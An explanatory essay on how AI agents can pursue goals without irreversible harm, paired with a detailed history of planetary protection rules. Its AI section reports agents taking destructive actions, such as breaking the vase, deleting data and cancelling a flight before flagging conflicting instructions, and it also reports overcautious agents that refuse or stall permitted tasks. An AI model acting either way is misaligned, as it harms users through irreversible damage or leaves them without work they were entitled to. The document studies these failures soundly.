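# Teaching AI agents to avoid irreversible harm while pursuing their goals

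## The problem: reaching a goal without doing what cannot be undone

A robot has to move boxes across a room, and a vase of water stands on the shortest path. If the robot earns a reward only for moving the boxes, it will probably knock the vase over. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used this example to introduce a problem that now concerns all AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions on their own in pursuit of a goal. An agent can often reach its goal faster by doing something that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Researchers look for ways to recognise such actions in advance and keep the agent from taking them, without making it useless for its job.

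The robot is working correctly, but its designers specified only what they wanted moved and left out everything else they cared about. They could deduct points for a broken vase, but the room also contains electrical sockets that the robot could short and walls that it could damage. Amodei and colleagues doubted that designers could identify and penalise every such disruption. More generally, they argued that a goal which covers one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task. They also expected side effects to do harm on average, because people have usually arranged a room the way they like it and most unplanned changes make it worse.

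### How a goal becomes a number

The technical vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns how to act from rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a loop between an agent and its environment, the world outside the agent. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, which here means where the robot, the box and the vase are and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is something the agent can do next, such as moving one step left. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a single number that depends on the state and the action and indicates how well the agent is doing.

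A good policy does not simply grab the largest reward at every step. In the formula that Murphy gives, the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected sum of rewards:

$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time $t$, $R$ is the reward function, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible random outcomes.

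Suppose the agent earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 for each step. The straight path takes 6 steps and breaks the vase, while the path around it takes 8. Going straight earns 10 − 6 = 4 points and going around earns 2, so the agent goes straight. Breaking the vase doesn't affect the score, so the totals would be the same if it were a museum piece or if there were a hundred vases in a row. If the designers deduct 5 points for breaking the vase, the straight path earns −1 and the agent goes around. A deduction of only 1 point would still leave the straight path ahead, 3 to 2. The designers therefore have to think of the vase and make the deduction large enough.

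Many of the agents in use today consist of a large language model, a program that produces text, connected to tools with which it can edit files, send email or spend money. For such an agent, the state includes the contents of disks, mailboxes and accounts, an action is a call to one of the tools, and the goal is usually an instruction in plain words. The argument about the vase applies only in part, because a language model has learned from human writing that people mind losing their files, and nobody has to list that for it. But its mistakes can still do lasting harm. A developer can filter a harmful sentence out of a chatbot's answer, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that no filter helps once an agent has deleted a file, sent an email or made a payment. Real cases of deleted data are already on record. The same review goes too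 far in calling agents' actions irreversible without qualification, since a deleted file may have a backup.

### Side effects and irreversible actions

A *side effect* is a change to the world that is neither part of the agent's goal nor needed to reach it. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, gives two examples. The robot that breaks the vase causes a side effect, since it could easily have gone around. A cooking robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, so the broken eggs are not a side effect, even though nobody can put them back together. Whether a change is a side effect therefore does not depend on whether it can be reversed.

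Some researchers use the term "negative side effect" more widely. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, include any undesired effect that occurs in addition to the intended ones, even if the agent cannot avoid it. Their example is a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians when every road to the destination has puddles. The narrower definition excludes this splashing because no route avoids it, and somebody has to decide whether the trip is worth it. They also collected cases from ordinary life, including one in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. The owner could presumably clean that up, though it would take time and be frustrating.

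An action is *irreversible* for an actor if the actor, with the means it has, cannot afterward restore the earlier state in the respects that matter. The definition depends on the actor because one actor may easily undo what another cannot. In one of the simulated worlds of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments on a grid, an agent has to get past a box that it can push but not pull. If it takes the short path, it pushes the box into a corner and cannot get it out. On a longer path, it pushes the box sideways and can still move it back. A person could undo the push into the corner by lifting the box out.

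The phrase "in the respects that matter" is needed because almost nothing can be reversed in every detail. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, observe that even the careful agent in the box world cannot return to the exact starting position, because after pushing the box back it is on the other side of the box. A test that required an exact return would treat both paths as equally irreversible and give the agent no reason to take the better one. Someone therefore has to decide that the box's position matters but the agent's does not.

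Definitions also differ on who must be able to undo a change for it to count as reversible. Saisubramanian and colleagues call marks on a wall reversible because somebody can repaint it, even if the robot needs outside help, and a broken vase irreversible whatever the agent's skills. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set a stricter standard for agents that work on computers. They consider *restoration*, which means bringing back the earlier state itself, and give three requirements for doing so exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the actor must already be able to write that state back without another person's intervention, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. Deleting a message posted by mistake fails the last requirement if people have read it, because they still know what it said. Restoration can also do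 damage if a colleague has worked on a file since the agent changed it, because putting back the saved copy erases the colleague's work.

*Compensation* makes up for a change without restoring the earlier state. Database researchers have worked with the idea for decades. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, described it as undoing effects "in a semantic manner" and gave the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The shop can refund the money, but the sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list, and the shop needs a policy for each of these. A refund for a cancelled flight is also compensation, because the traveller gets the money back but may not be able to get the same seat again.

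### Two ways to fail

An agent can fail by destroying something, as the robot does with the vase, or by becoming so cautious that it does not do its task. A designer can easily replace one failure with the other. Using the invented numbers from above, suppose the designers respond to the loss of the vase by deducting 12 points for every object the robot displaces. Carrying the box around the vase then scores 10 − 8 − 12 = −10 points, while standing still scores 0, so the robot protects the vase but does not move the box.

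A flat prohibition can have the same result. Krakovna and colleagues consider a rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable. Under that rule, the agent cannot make an omelette, however large the reward. They prefer a penalty that a sufficiently valuable goal can outweigh. They regard avoiding certain bad behaviours as the minimum for an agent "to be both safe and useful".

Self-driving cars in Boston were too cautious around seagulls. Developers had programmed the cars not to run into obstacles, so they stopped when the birds did not move. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the developers later added the knowledge that a car can edge forward, startle the birds and drive on. Better information removed the conflict in that case, but in others the agent has to give up some performance to avoid the harm. How much it should give up depends on what its users will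 tolerate, which is hard to determine when the gain and the harm are difficult to compare, such as minutes saved and pedestrians splashed.

A method for preventing irreversible harm has to let the agent reach its goal as well as avoid the harm. A test of only one of these is easy to pass. For example, an agent that refuses every task never breaks a vase. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a test of 263 pairs of tasks for language-model agents. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, so that the agent should go ahead with one and should decline or ask for clarification on the other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores 0%, and one that decides at random scores at most 25% on average.

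The best of the 17 models tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models were right in 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted and in 59.1% of those where they should have held back. Only one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, did better at holding back than at acting. When asked to cancel and rebook a flight, seven models cancelled it before flagging that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which could leave a real traveller without a flight.

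Liu and colleagues included many reasons for holding back that have little to do with irreversible harm, such as a missing detail in the request or a tool that does not exist, so their scores measure restraint in general. They tested no models newer than May 2026. In one comparison that does bear directly on irreversibility, the models were no more careful when a task involved changing something, such as files or accounts. They held back correctly 58.5% of the time on those tasks and 61.8% of the time on tasks that called only for a report.

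### The same problem in space exploration

Space scientists faced a similar problem soon after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The American geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that spacecraft would carry bacteria from Earth to other worlds before anyone had looked for life there. In a memorandum that December, *Lunar Biology?*, Lederberg (1957) used the dust on the Moon as an example. The dust might contain living spores, which would show that life can survive a journey through space. But if a probe crashed there first and scattered spores from Earth, scientists might no longer be able to tell from a later sample whether the dust had already contained any. *Launching a New Science*, from the National Library of Medicine, recounts that Lederberg's letters persuaded the president of the US National Academy of Sciences to put the matter before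 its council. The council adopted a resolution on 8 February 1958 urging scientists to plan their studies of the Moon and planets carefully, because the first missions might spoil important later experiments or make them "impossible forever after" (National Academy of Sciences, 1958). It also asked the International Council of Scientific Unions to help assess the danger of contamination and develop ways to prevent it. This led to the practice of *planetary protection*, whose rules COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, maintains.

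Nobody in 1958 knew what was at stake on the Moon or Mars, and finding out was a large part of the reason to go. Lederberg and Cowie (1958), in *Moondust*, hoped that the lunar dust, undisturbed by air or life, held a record of cosmic history that bore on the origin of life. An agent that comes across an unlabelled folder on somebody's disk is in a similar position, because the folder may contain rubbish or ten years of work. In both cases the goal is worth pursuing, so giving it up is not a solution. NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) describes how scientists later looked for an acceptable probability of contamination, low enough to protect research but not so low that spacecraft became prohibitively expensive. Neither the agent nor the space programme gets a second try. A committee that met in The Hague in May 1958, after the Academy's appeal, saw that a thermonuclear explosion on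 another planet would yield valuable seismic data about the interior but might ruin any later radiochemical analysis. Bacteria are a harder problem than fallout because they multiply. If organisms from Earth spread on Mars before the search for life there is over, a later mission that finds microbes may be unable to tell whether they were there first.

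## How planetary protection limits irreversible contamination

The International Council of Scientific Unions formed the Committee on Contamination by Extraterrestrial Exploration (CETEX), which met in The Hague in May 1958. According to the National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017), CETEX recommended a code of conduct for space missions. Its members wanted a compromise between unrestricted exploration and complete protection. They regarded sterilisation as a temporary measure, since a planet had to stay clean only until scientists could study it.

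COSPAR took over the problem and kept this idea. Its rules address forward contamination, which is the carrying of Earth organisms or organic material to another world. They aim to keep the chance of contamination low for as long as scientists need to look for native life, not to keep Mars free of Earth life for ever. Engineers could not build a spacecraft to such a rule until somebody decided how low the chance should be and for how long.

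### From a time limit to a number

COSPAR based its first standard on a calculation by the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg later explained in *Contamination of Mars* (1967) that the aim was to carry out a large number of biological experiments on Mars before contamination became likely. Sagan and Coleman wanted a 99.9% chance of completing the experiments before contamination occurred. One of their scenarios, quoted in the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, had 60 landers and 30 flybys and orbiters, with 1,200 experiments in all. From such assumptions, they calculated how many living microbes a single lander could be allowed to release on average.

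A COSPAR study group met in Florence in May 1964 to choose the figures. Each member gave a best estimate for every quantity in the calculation, and after some rounds of discussion the group settled on an average of one released microbe per 10,000 landers. Nobody had measured most of these quantities on Mars. Three years later, Sagan and colleagues wrote that they were still "very ignorant of the relevant parameters".

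Sagan and colleagues defended a strict standard against critics who thought that microbes trapped inside a spacecraft would almost never get out. If nothing else limited its growth, a single microbe that divided once a month could fill the soil of Mars as densely as Earth's in less than a decade. Sagan's group therefore refused to treat a risk of 1 in 100 as zero, and put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to relax the rules.

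The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gave the concern legal force. Article IX requires states to explore other worlds "so as to avoid their harmful contamination" and to adopt appropriate measures where necessary, and Article VI makes them responsible for what private companies do in space. The treaty contains no numbers; those come from COSPAR's policy, which COSPAR (2026) describes as a voluntary standard that is not legally binding. EARTH Magazine's *Protecting planets from us* is therefore wrong to present sterilisation as a treaty obligation and COSPAR as the body that enforces it.

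### The Coleman-Sagan formula

Researchers have written the calculation in several ways. The National Academies use this version:

$$P_c = N_0 \times R \times P_S \times P_I \times P_R \times P_g$$

- $P_c$ is the probability that the mission contaminates the planet.
- $N_0$ is the number of microbes on the spacecraft before sterilisation.
- $R$ is the fraction of them that sterilisation leaves alive.
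- $P_S$ is the chance that a microbe survives the flight and the entry.
- $P_I$ is the chance that the spacecraft hits the surface, which is 1 for a lander that arrives as planned.
- $P_R$ is the chance that a surviving microbe gets out of the spacecraft.
- $P_g$ is the chance that a microbe outside the spacecraft grows and multiplies there.

The product is the average number of microbes that take hold. It approximates the probability that at least one takes hold only when it is far below 1.

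Here is an example in which every number is illustrative. A lander carries 300,000 microbes, and its builders do not sterilise it, so $R$ is 1. One microbe in ten survives the journey and one survivor in ten gets out. The chance that a released microbe multiplies is 1 in 100 million, or $10^{-8}$:

$$P_c = 300{,}000 \times 1 \times 0.1 \times 1 \times 0.1 \times 10^{-8} = 3\times10^{-5}$$

If the mission has an allowance of 1 in 10,000, or $10^{-4}$, the lander may fly. If $P_g$ were a thousand times larger, at $10^{-5}$, and nothing else changed, $P_c$ would rise to 3 in 100, or $3\times10^{-2}$. That is 300 times the allowance, so the lander would fail. Its builders would have to heat it until only one microbe in 10,000 was left, which would bring $P_c$ down to $3\times10^{-6}$.

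The expensive decision whether to heat the spacecraft thus depends on $P_g$, the factor that scientists know least about. Engineers can estimate $P_I$ from the record of crashes and $P_S$ from experiments with hardy microbes. For $P_g$, the National Academies found "little scientific basis", and they report that estimates published between 1964 and 1978 differed by up to a factor of 10 billion, so a thousandfold change is small by comparison.

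The multiplication also assumes that each microbe's fate is independent of the others', as Harrison and North (1973) pointed out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*. But all the microbes land on the same planet, and scientists are unsure whether a microbe would survive there mainly because they are unsure what Mars is like. Harrison and North considered an extreme case, in which there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that Mars suits every Earth microbe and otherwise it kills them all. Releasing 100 microbes then carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, the same as releasing one, whereas the formula gives 1 in 100. They expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two.

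If they are right, the formula tends to overstate both the danger from a large number of microbes and the benefit of cleaning. In the extreme case, cutting the number of released microbes from 100 to 10 does not reduce the risk of contaminating Mars. Harrison and North saw a second dependence that could make contamination more likely. A crash releases more microbes than a soft landing and may happen far from the planned site, perhaps nearer to polar water, so the number released and their chance of growing can rise together.

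### What 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 apply to

The resolutions apply the two figures to different events and different numbers of missions, although writers on planetary protection give each as "the" limit.

In 1964 COSPAR accepted a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 that there was "a single viable organism aboard any spacecraft" meant to land on a planet or enter its atmosphere. This per-spacecraft limit was stricter than the study group's calculation, which counted only microbes that escaped onto the surface. Sagan and colleagues attributed the difference to the group's ignorance of what happens to a spacecraft over decades on Mars.

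In 1969 COSPAR agreed on 1 in 1,000 as the highest acceptable probability "that a planet will be contaminated during the period of biological exploration", and it divided this total among the spacefaring nations. Harrison and North date a resolution with the same limit to 1966. They also describe how NASA's planetary quarantine officer divided the American share among the planned missions so that together they stayed within the total.

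| Limit | Event | Applies to | Adopted or in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | A lander or atmospheric probe has a living organism aboard | Each spacecraft | 1964 |
| 3 in 100,000 | An unsterilised flyby craft or orbiter hits the planet by accident | Each spacecraft | 1964 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Earth organisms contaminate a planet during the period of biological exploration | All missions together | 1969; still the default in 2026 |
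| 1 in 10,000 | Part of a launch vehicle hits Mars within 50 years | Each launch | 2026 policy |
| 1 in 10,000 | A living Earth organism reaches a part of an icy world warm enough for growth within 1,000 years | Each mission | 2026 policy |

The first and third limits are roughly consistent. If 60 landers each had exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying an organism, the chance that at least one carried an organism would be about 6 in 1,000. The chance of contaminating the planet would then stay within 1 in 1,000 only if no more than about one in six of those organisms went on to contaminate it, even ignoring the flybys.

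Some of the confusion comes from later authors. Steg and Cornell, in *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*, give 1 in 1,000 for an organism aboard a lander. This may be the revised standard rather than a mistake, since Sagan and colleagues mention that COSPAR later changed its 1964 figure. Brener and Cockell (2025), in *Rethinking planetary protection*, take 1 in 1,000 as the limit for any one mission to Mars, but the current policy, like the 1969 decision, applies it to the planet over the whole period. The difference matters in practice because ten missions that each used up an allowance of 1 in 1,000 would together bring the risk to about 1 in 100.

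### Viking and the move to categories

Engineers cleaned NASA's two Viking landers, launched in 1975 to look for life on Mars, until each had at most 300 bacterial spores per square metre and 300,000 on all its surfaces. They then baked each lander in dry heat, which they credited with killing all but one spore in 10,000, leaving about 30. That figure is an estimate based on the count before heating and the known effect of the heat, not a count of the surviving spores. *New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars*, an assessment of the landings, put the probability of contamination at 6 in a million for each lander.

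Viking also produced the first substantial measurements from the surface, and the US National Research Council used them in 1978 to set new values of $P_g$. For the regions outside the polar caps, it chose less than 1 in 10 billion above ground and 1 in 100 million below. For the caps, it chose 1 in 10 million. The National Academies describe these values as subjective, and people continued to dispute them. In 1982 NASA proposed that COSPAR stop centring its policy on the calculation. COSPAR agreed in 1984 and replaced the calculation with categories based on where a mission is going and what it will do there.

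The National Research Council endorsed the change in 1992, calling the potential for contaminating Mars "difficult, if not impossible" to estimate. It now thought Earth life so unlikely to grow on Mars that nobody needed to bake a lander just to stop it from spreading. But a few microbes could still mislead an instrument looking for life, so the Council recommended that landers with such instruments meet Viking's post-heating standard and that all others meet its pre-heating standard. COSPAR adopted this and in 2002 added a class for landers that visit the places on Mars where life has the best chance.

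COSPAR still traces the limit of 300,000 spores to an assumed chance of 1 in 10,000 that a lander meets conditions suitable for growth. But a project now has to show a spore count, which its engineers can obtain with swabs, rather than defend a guess about Martian biology.

They count a spore if it survives 15 minutes at 80 °C and then grows on a standard nutrient plate within three days. Different teams can measure this count in the same way, so it serves as a stand-in for *bioburden*, the number of microbes on a spacecraft. It is incomplete, since the National Academies note that laboratory cultures can miss up to 99% of the microbes in a population. The Mars 2020 team took more than 16,000 biological samples while the Perseverance rover was being assembled. It arrived at a total of 373,000 spores, 25.4% below the limit, according to *Planetary Protection Implementation and Verification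 Approach for the Mars 2020 Mission*.

### The rules in the January 2026 text

COSPAR reorganised its policy in 2024 but changed little of substance. COSPAR (2024) put the reasoning behind the categories into a separate chapter and stated that it contained no new technical directions. The Panel on Planetary Protection deliberately left the outer Solar System for later, and its proposals went into the next version, which COSPAR's Bureau approved on 7 November 2025 and published in January 2026. COSPAR began to revise that version in August 2026. The table gives the categories as they stand in the January 2026 version.

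| Category | Target and type of mission | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as Mercury or Io | No contamination controls for the target |
| II | Any mission to a body of interest where the chance of harmful contamination is remote, such as Venus, the Moon, comets and the giant planets | A short plan and reports, including the site of any impact; for most targets, and for landings on the Moon, a list of organic materials |
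| III | Flybys and orbiters at Mars and, by default, at icy worlds | Fuller documents, cleanroom assembly, and proof that the craft is unlikely to hit or contaminate the target, or that it is clean enough |
| IVa | Mars landers without instruments to look for living organisms | At most 300,000 spores on surfaces, 300 per square metre on average and 500,000 in total |
| IVb | Mars landers that look for living organisms | As IVa, and at most 30 spores on the surfaces of the whole lander or of the parts that handle samples |
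| IVc | Mars landers that enter a special region | As IVa, and at most 30 spores on the surfaces of the whole lander or, if it lands elsewhere and then moves in, of the parts that touch the region |
| IV, icy worlds | Landers and probes, by default | The 1 in 10,000 limit, with cleaning and analysis to show that the mission meets it |
| V | Any mission that returns samples to Earth | The duties of the outward journey; for Mars and other bodies that might have life, containment or sterilisation as well |

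For IVa, the figure of 300,000 spores covers only those on surfaces, while the figure of 500,000 also includes spores in joints and inside materials such as paint and foam. Under IVb and IVc, a project that sterilises only some parts of its lander must also keep those parts from picking up microbes again.

A *special region* is a place on Mars where Earth organisms are likely to multiply, or where Martian life has a high chance of existing. To meet COSPAR's criteria for the growth of Earth organisms, a place must have a temperature of at least −28 °C and a water activity of at least 0.5 at the same time. Water activity measures how much of the water is available to life, and pure water has a value of 1. Both thresholds leave a margin below the limits that biologists have reported for life on Earth. COSPAR has not yet identified any region with a high chance of Martian life, because nobody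 has the information to do so. A spacecraft can also create a special region, for instance by warming buried ice, and COSPAR asks for each such case to be judged separately.

The *period of biological exploration* is how long a world must be kept uncontaminated so that scientists can search it for life. In the 1960s some planners counted it in missions and experiments, and in 1969 COSPAR set it at twenty years, from 1968 to 1988. Those years passed without an answer about whether life existed there. For Mars, the period now runs for 50 years from the launch of each spacecraft, so every new launch moves the end later. For icy worlds it is 1,000 years, counted from the beginning of this century. COSPAR bases the difference on how often it expects to send missions, so the periods reflect budgets and travel times as much as biology. A mission to an icy world must therefore account for the contamination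 its wreckage might cause over a period twenty times as long as for a Mars mission.

The 2026 text defines *icy worlds* as bodies with an outer shell made mostly of water ice and enough mass to be nearly round. It lists 27 of them, from the dwarf planet Ceres to Pluto and beyond. Earlier versions had special rules only for Jupiter's moon Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus, where an ocean may lie close to the surface. Other icy bodies went into Category II, some only after an awkward extra procedure. COSPAR now puts every icy world in Category III or IV unless the mission team can justify Category II.

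To do that, the team must show a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 that any part of the spacecraft reaches a place warmer than −28 °C within the 1,000 years. It has to assume the worst crash angle and speed and calculate how long the ice would take to carry debris down. An earlier study of Ganymede, Jupiter's largest moon, found that this would take at least 7,000 years, which is long enough. COSPAR doubts that anyone could show the same for Europa or Enceladus, because of possible shallow water and plumes. A mission that stays in Category III or IV must meet the same limit for a living organism rather than any part of the spacecraft, so its team can include the ways that cleaning, radiation and cold reduce the risk.

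The temperature test replaces an older test based on the presence of liquid water. Some brines on Earth stay liquid below −40 °C, but nothing can live in them, so the old test could have put places off limits that no Earth organism could colonise.

Category V also covers the reverse danger, that a returning spacecraft brings something harmful to Earth. For samples from Mars, COSPAR requires an "absolute prohibition of destructive impact" and containment of everything unsterilised that has touched the planet. For small bodies and icy worlds, the team answers six questions, such as whether the evidence indicates that the body never had liquid water. The sample must be contained unless at least one answer is a well-founded "yes", and "uncertain" counts the same as "no". If the container of a restricted sample seems damaged on the way home and the team cannot sterilise the contents, COSPAR tells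 the team to abandon the sample, even though returning it was the purpose of the mission, and to keep the spacecraft away from Earth and the Moon.

COSPAR has no comparable numbers for crewed missions to Mars. It keeps the same goals for these missions, but accepts that a crew will bring microbes in amounts nobody can fully specify and can't do everything inside closed systems.

### Reaching the goal by another route

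A project can sometimes meet a strict limit on microbes without killing them. The formula multiplies its factors, so a team can lower any one of them, and for an orbiter the obvious one is the chance of hitting the planet. For Mars orbiters, COSPAR lets teams either meet the spore limits of Category IVa or show that the chance of impact is at most 1% in the first 20 years after launch and at most 5% in the following 30.

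The team behind the Emirates Mars Mission, the United Arab Emirates' first interplanetary mission, chose the second option. Its spacecraft, Hope, was to study the Martian atmosphere from orbit. Amiri, Brain and colleagues (2022) report in *The Emirates Mars Mission* that the team compared the two options early on, and that its leaders saw a bioburden programme as the greater risk to a project with a tight budget and a fixed launch date. The intended orbit was between about 20,000 and 43,000 kilometres above the surface, so the mission had little need to bring the spacecraft near the ground.

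The dangerous part of the mission was the trip to Mars. The team launched Hope on a course that would miss the planet and corrected it in steps, so that if the spacecraft failed in the first weeks, it would fly past. Sharaf (2017), in *Planetary Protection in Emirates Mars Mission*, adds that the first correction would also show that the craft could steer, before anyone relied on it near the planet. Even after Hope made that correction on 11 August 2020, the range of likely errors in its course did not overlap the zone in which it would hit Mars.

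Amiri and colleagues assumed at each key point that Hope would never carry out another manoeuvre, and checked where it would drift. This severe assumption meant they did not need to estimate a failure rate, which a team building a new spacecraft could hardly have known. They still had to do extensive trajectory analysis and shield the pressure vessels against micrometeorites. Hope entered orbit on 9 February 2021 and made its observations. Like the robot that carries its box around the vase, it reached its goal by a path that was unlikely to cause irreversible damage.

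The mission could do this because its goal was to observe the atmosphere from far away. A lander that has to drill into the ground cannot lower its chance of touching Mars. The orbiter limits are also fairly loose, since they allow an uncleaned spacecraft up to a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the planet in the first two decades. But these limits apply to impact, and a crash would not necessarily put a living microbe where it could grow.

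JUICE, the European Space Agency's mission to Jupiter's icy moons, had a tighter limit. Its route includes two flybys of Europa, and the chance of contaminating that moon has to stay below 1 in 10,000. The early plan, described in *Planetary Protection for the JUpiter ICy moons Explorer (JUICE) Mission Candidate*, was already to avoid active sterilisation. Erd (2023), in *JUICE Mission Overview and Planetary Protection Approach*, describes how the team showed that it met the limit by calculating the chance of an accidental collision. The team simulated a random loss of control after each planned manoeuvre around Jupiter and tracked where the spacecraft would go. The estimated chance of a collision was 7.4 in 100,000. That is only about a quarter below the limit, but the calculation in effect counts every collision as contamination, including those that would leave no surviving microbes.

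Erd also reports the risk of the rocket's upper stage hitting Mars, which must stay within a limit of 1 in 10,000. None of the simulated flights ended in an impact, but a finite number of simulations cannot rule out a rare event. The team therefore reported an upper bound of 9.6 in 100,000 at 99% confidence, just inside the limit, rather than a risk of zero.

NASA's Europa Clipper, which will make repeated close passes of Jupiter's moon Europa, shows why teams look for alternatives to sterilisation. Relying on sterilisation alone would have meant cutting the number of microbes by a factor of 10 trillion before launch, according to the *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary (2024)*. Most electronics and optics cannot survive that treatment or become too unreliable afterwards. A spacecraft with damaged electronics is more likely to lose control and crash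 into the moon that the sterilisation was supposed to protect. The project instead set out to show that Europa Clipper was very unlikely to hit Europa by accident.

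## The disputes over the planetary protection rules

An orbiter can often meet the rules by keeping its distance, but a rover that looks for life has to touch the ground, preferably where life could exist, and COSPAR protects those places most strictly. Some astrobiologists therefore argue that the rules obstruct the search they were meant to protect. Other critics object to the numbers in the rules or the cost of following them. In 2026, both NASA and COSPAR began to change the rules for Mars.

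### Whether the rules prevent the search for life

Fairén, Parro and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for Life on Mars Before It Is Too Late*, complained that no lander since the two Vikings had carried true life-detection instruments, and that no mission had set out to explore a special region, a place where Earth microbes could multiply or Martian ones might live. The European Space Agency's (ESA) Rosalind Franklin rover is meant to look for signs of past and present life, but it will not be allowed into special regions because it will not be clean enough. Planetary protection rules also kept NASA's Curiosity rover away from dark streaks on slopes in Gale Crater that might have been salty water, though its instruments could at least have tested whether the streaks were wet. If the streaks are flows of dry sand, as other researchers have proposed, they never needed protection, and the ban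 delayed finding that out.

Fairén and colleagues want space agencies to relax the rules for robots and search the special regions before astronauts arrive. A robot's microbes die off without being replaced, but a habitat that keeps a crew alive also keeps microbes alive, and leaks or waste can release them.

They consider the risk from robots small. Nobody has shown that an Earth microbe can reproduce under all the conditions of the Martian surface at once. Bacteria from Siberia have grown in cold, thin, oxygen-free air, but in a nutrient medium far richer than Martian soil. In the upper Dry Valleys of Antarctica, the wind constantly brings in new microbes, yet they barely survive in the soil near the surface, and Mars is colder and drier. Fairén and colleagues add that if Earth organisms could thrive on Mars, they would already be there, because meteorites and earlier spacecraft have carried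 them. This argument is good for the open surface but weaker for a sheltered, damp place, which spacecraft have avoided and which living microbes from a meteorite may never have reached.

John Rummel and Catharine Conley, who had both served as NASA's planetary protection officer, replied the same year in *Four Fallacies and an Oversight*. Fairén, Parro and colleagues (2018), in *Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?*, quote their objection that contamination from "poorly prepared robotic missions could spread as easily" as contamination from crews. Rummel and Conley also questioned whether special regions are the best places to look, since nobody has confirmed that any exist. They doubted that Mars scientists considered a search for living organisms a high priority. They also pointed out that Curiosity's chemistry laboratory had already detected enough contamination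 from Earth to swamp possible signals from Mars.

The two sides disagree about whether scientists could recognise such contamination. Fairén and colleagues would sequence the genetic material of any microbe found on Mars and see where it belongs on the tree of life. They would treat a close relative of a modern Earth species as contamination. Rummel and Conley objected that Martian life might have neither DNA nor RNA. Fairén and colleagues replied that nobody would mistake such life for Earth life. But Curiosity had trouble with chemical signals, and sequencing cannot trace a faint chemical signal to its source because it requires a microbe with enough intact genetic material.

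In their second article, Fairén and colleagues proposed that a rover need be no cleaner than earlier ones to search special regions. Citing an experiment in Earth's stratosphere, they expected one day of direct sunlight on Mars to kill or inactivate 99.999% of even the most radiation-resistant bacteria from cleanrooms. If sunlight reached all 300,000 spores that an ordinary lander may carry on its surfaces, about three would survive. But the lander may carry another 200,000 in joints and inside materials, where sunlight does not reach. A drill could bring some of these into contact with the sample.

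More recent work supports Fairén and colleagues on contamination of the ground around a lander. In *Dispersal of Bacterial Spores Away From Spacecraft on the Martian Surface*, the journalist Cowing (2026) presents a paper concluding that spores spreading from a landed spacecraft are unlikely to contaminate later life-detection samples. That would make it safer to land near a future search site, but the finding does not cover microbes a rover brings to its own sample.

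Rosalind Franklin's restriction is also less absurd than Fairén and colleagues suggest. According to *Habitability on Early Mars and the Search for Biosignatures*, the mission focuses on traces of ancient life, and its planners chose candidate landing sites accordingly. Such traces may lie in places that are dry today. Fairén and colleagues' objection still applies to a rover that looks for living organisms, although COSPAR requires less of such a rover if it lands outside a special region and drives in.

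### Arguments about the numbers

NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, has questioned where the limit of 1 in 10,000 came from. In a directive reproduced in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (Cowing, 2026), he traces it simply to what dry-heat sterilisation could achieve in the 1960s. Sagan and colleagues, who took part in the original work, traced it to the number of experiments that scientists wanted to finish on Mars. On either account, the limit rests on judgement. It could still be useful if engineers could tell whether a mission meets it, but that depends on factors that nobody has measured, above all the chance that a microbe grows.

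The problem is worse in the outer solar system. *Biological Contamination Prevention for Outer Solar System Moons of Astrobiological Interest* describes the requirements for Europa and Enceladus as resting on "a conservative estimate of poorly known parameters". Even the number of microbes on a spacecraft is partly extrapolated, because practical and budgetary limits keep engineers from swabbing every surface, as *Modeling of recovery efficiency of sampling devices* explains.

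In 2012 the US National Research Council advised against multiplying such estimates for icy worlds. According to Brener and Cockell, it objected that the factors are too uncertain and that nobody can safely assume they are independent. Errors also multiply, so if three factors are each ten times too low, the result is a thousand times too low. The Council proposed asking a series of yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether the destination lacks the liquid water that Earth life needs. One well-founded reason why Earth organisms could not grow there would be enough, and nobody would have to estimate the other factors. COSPAR uses such questions for samples returned to Earth, but its 2026 rules for icy worlds still contain a probability limit.

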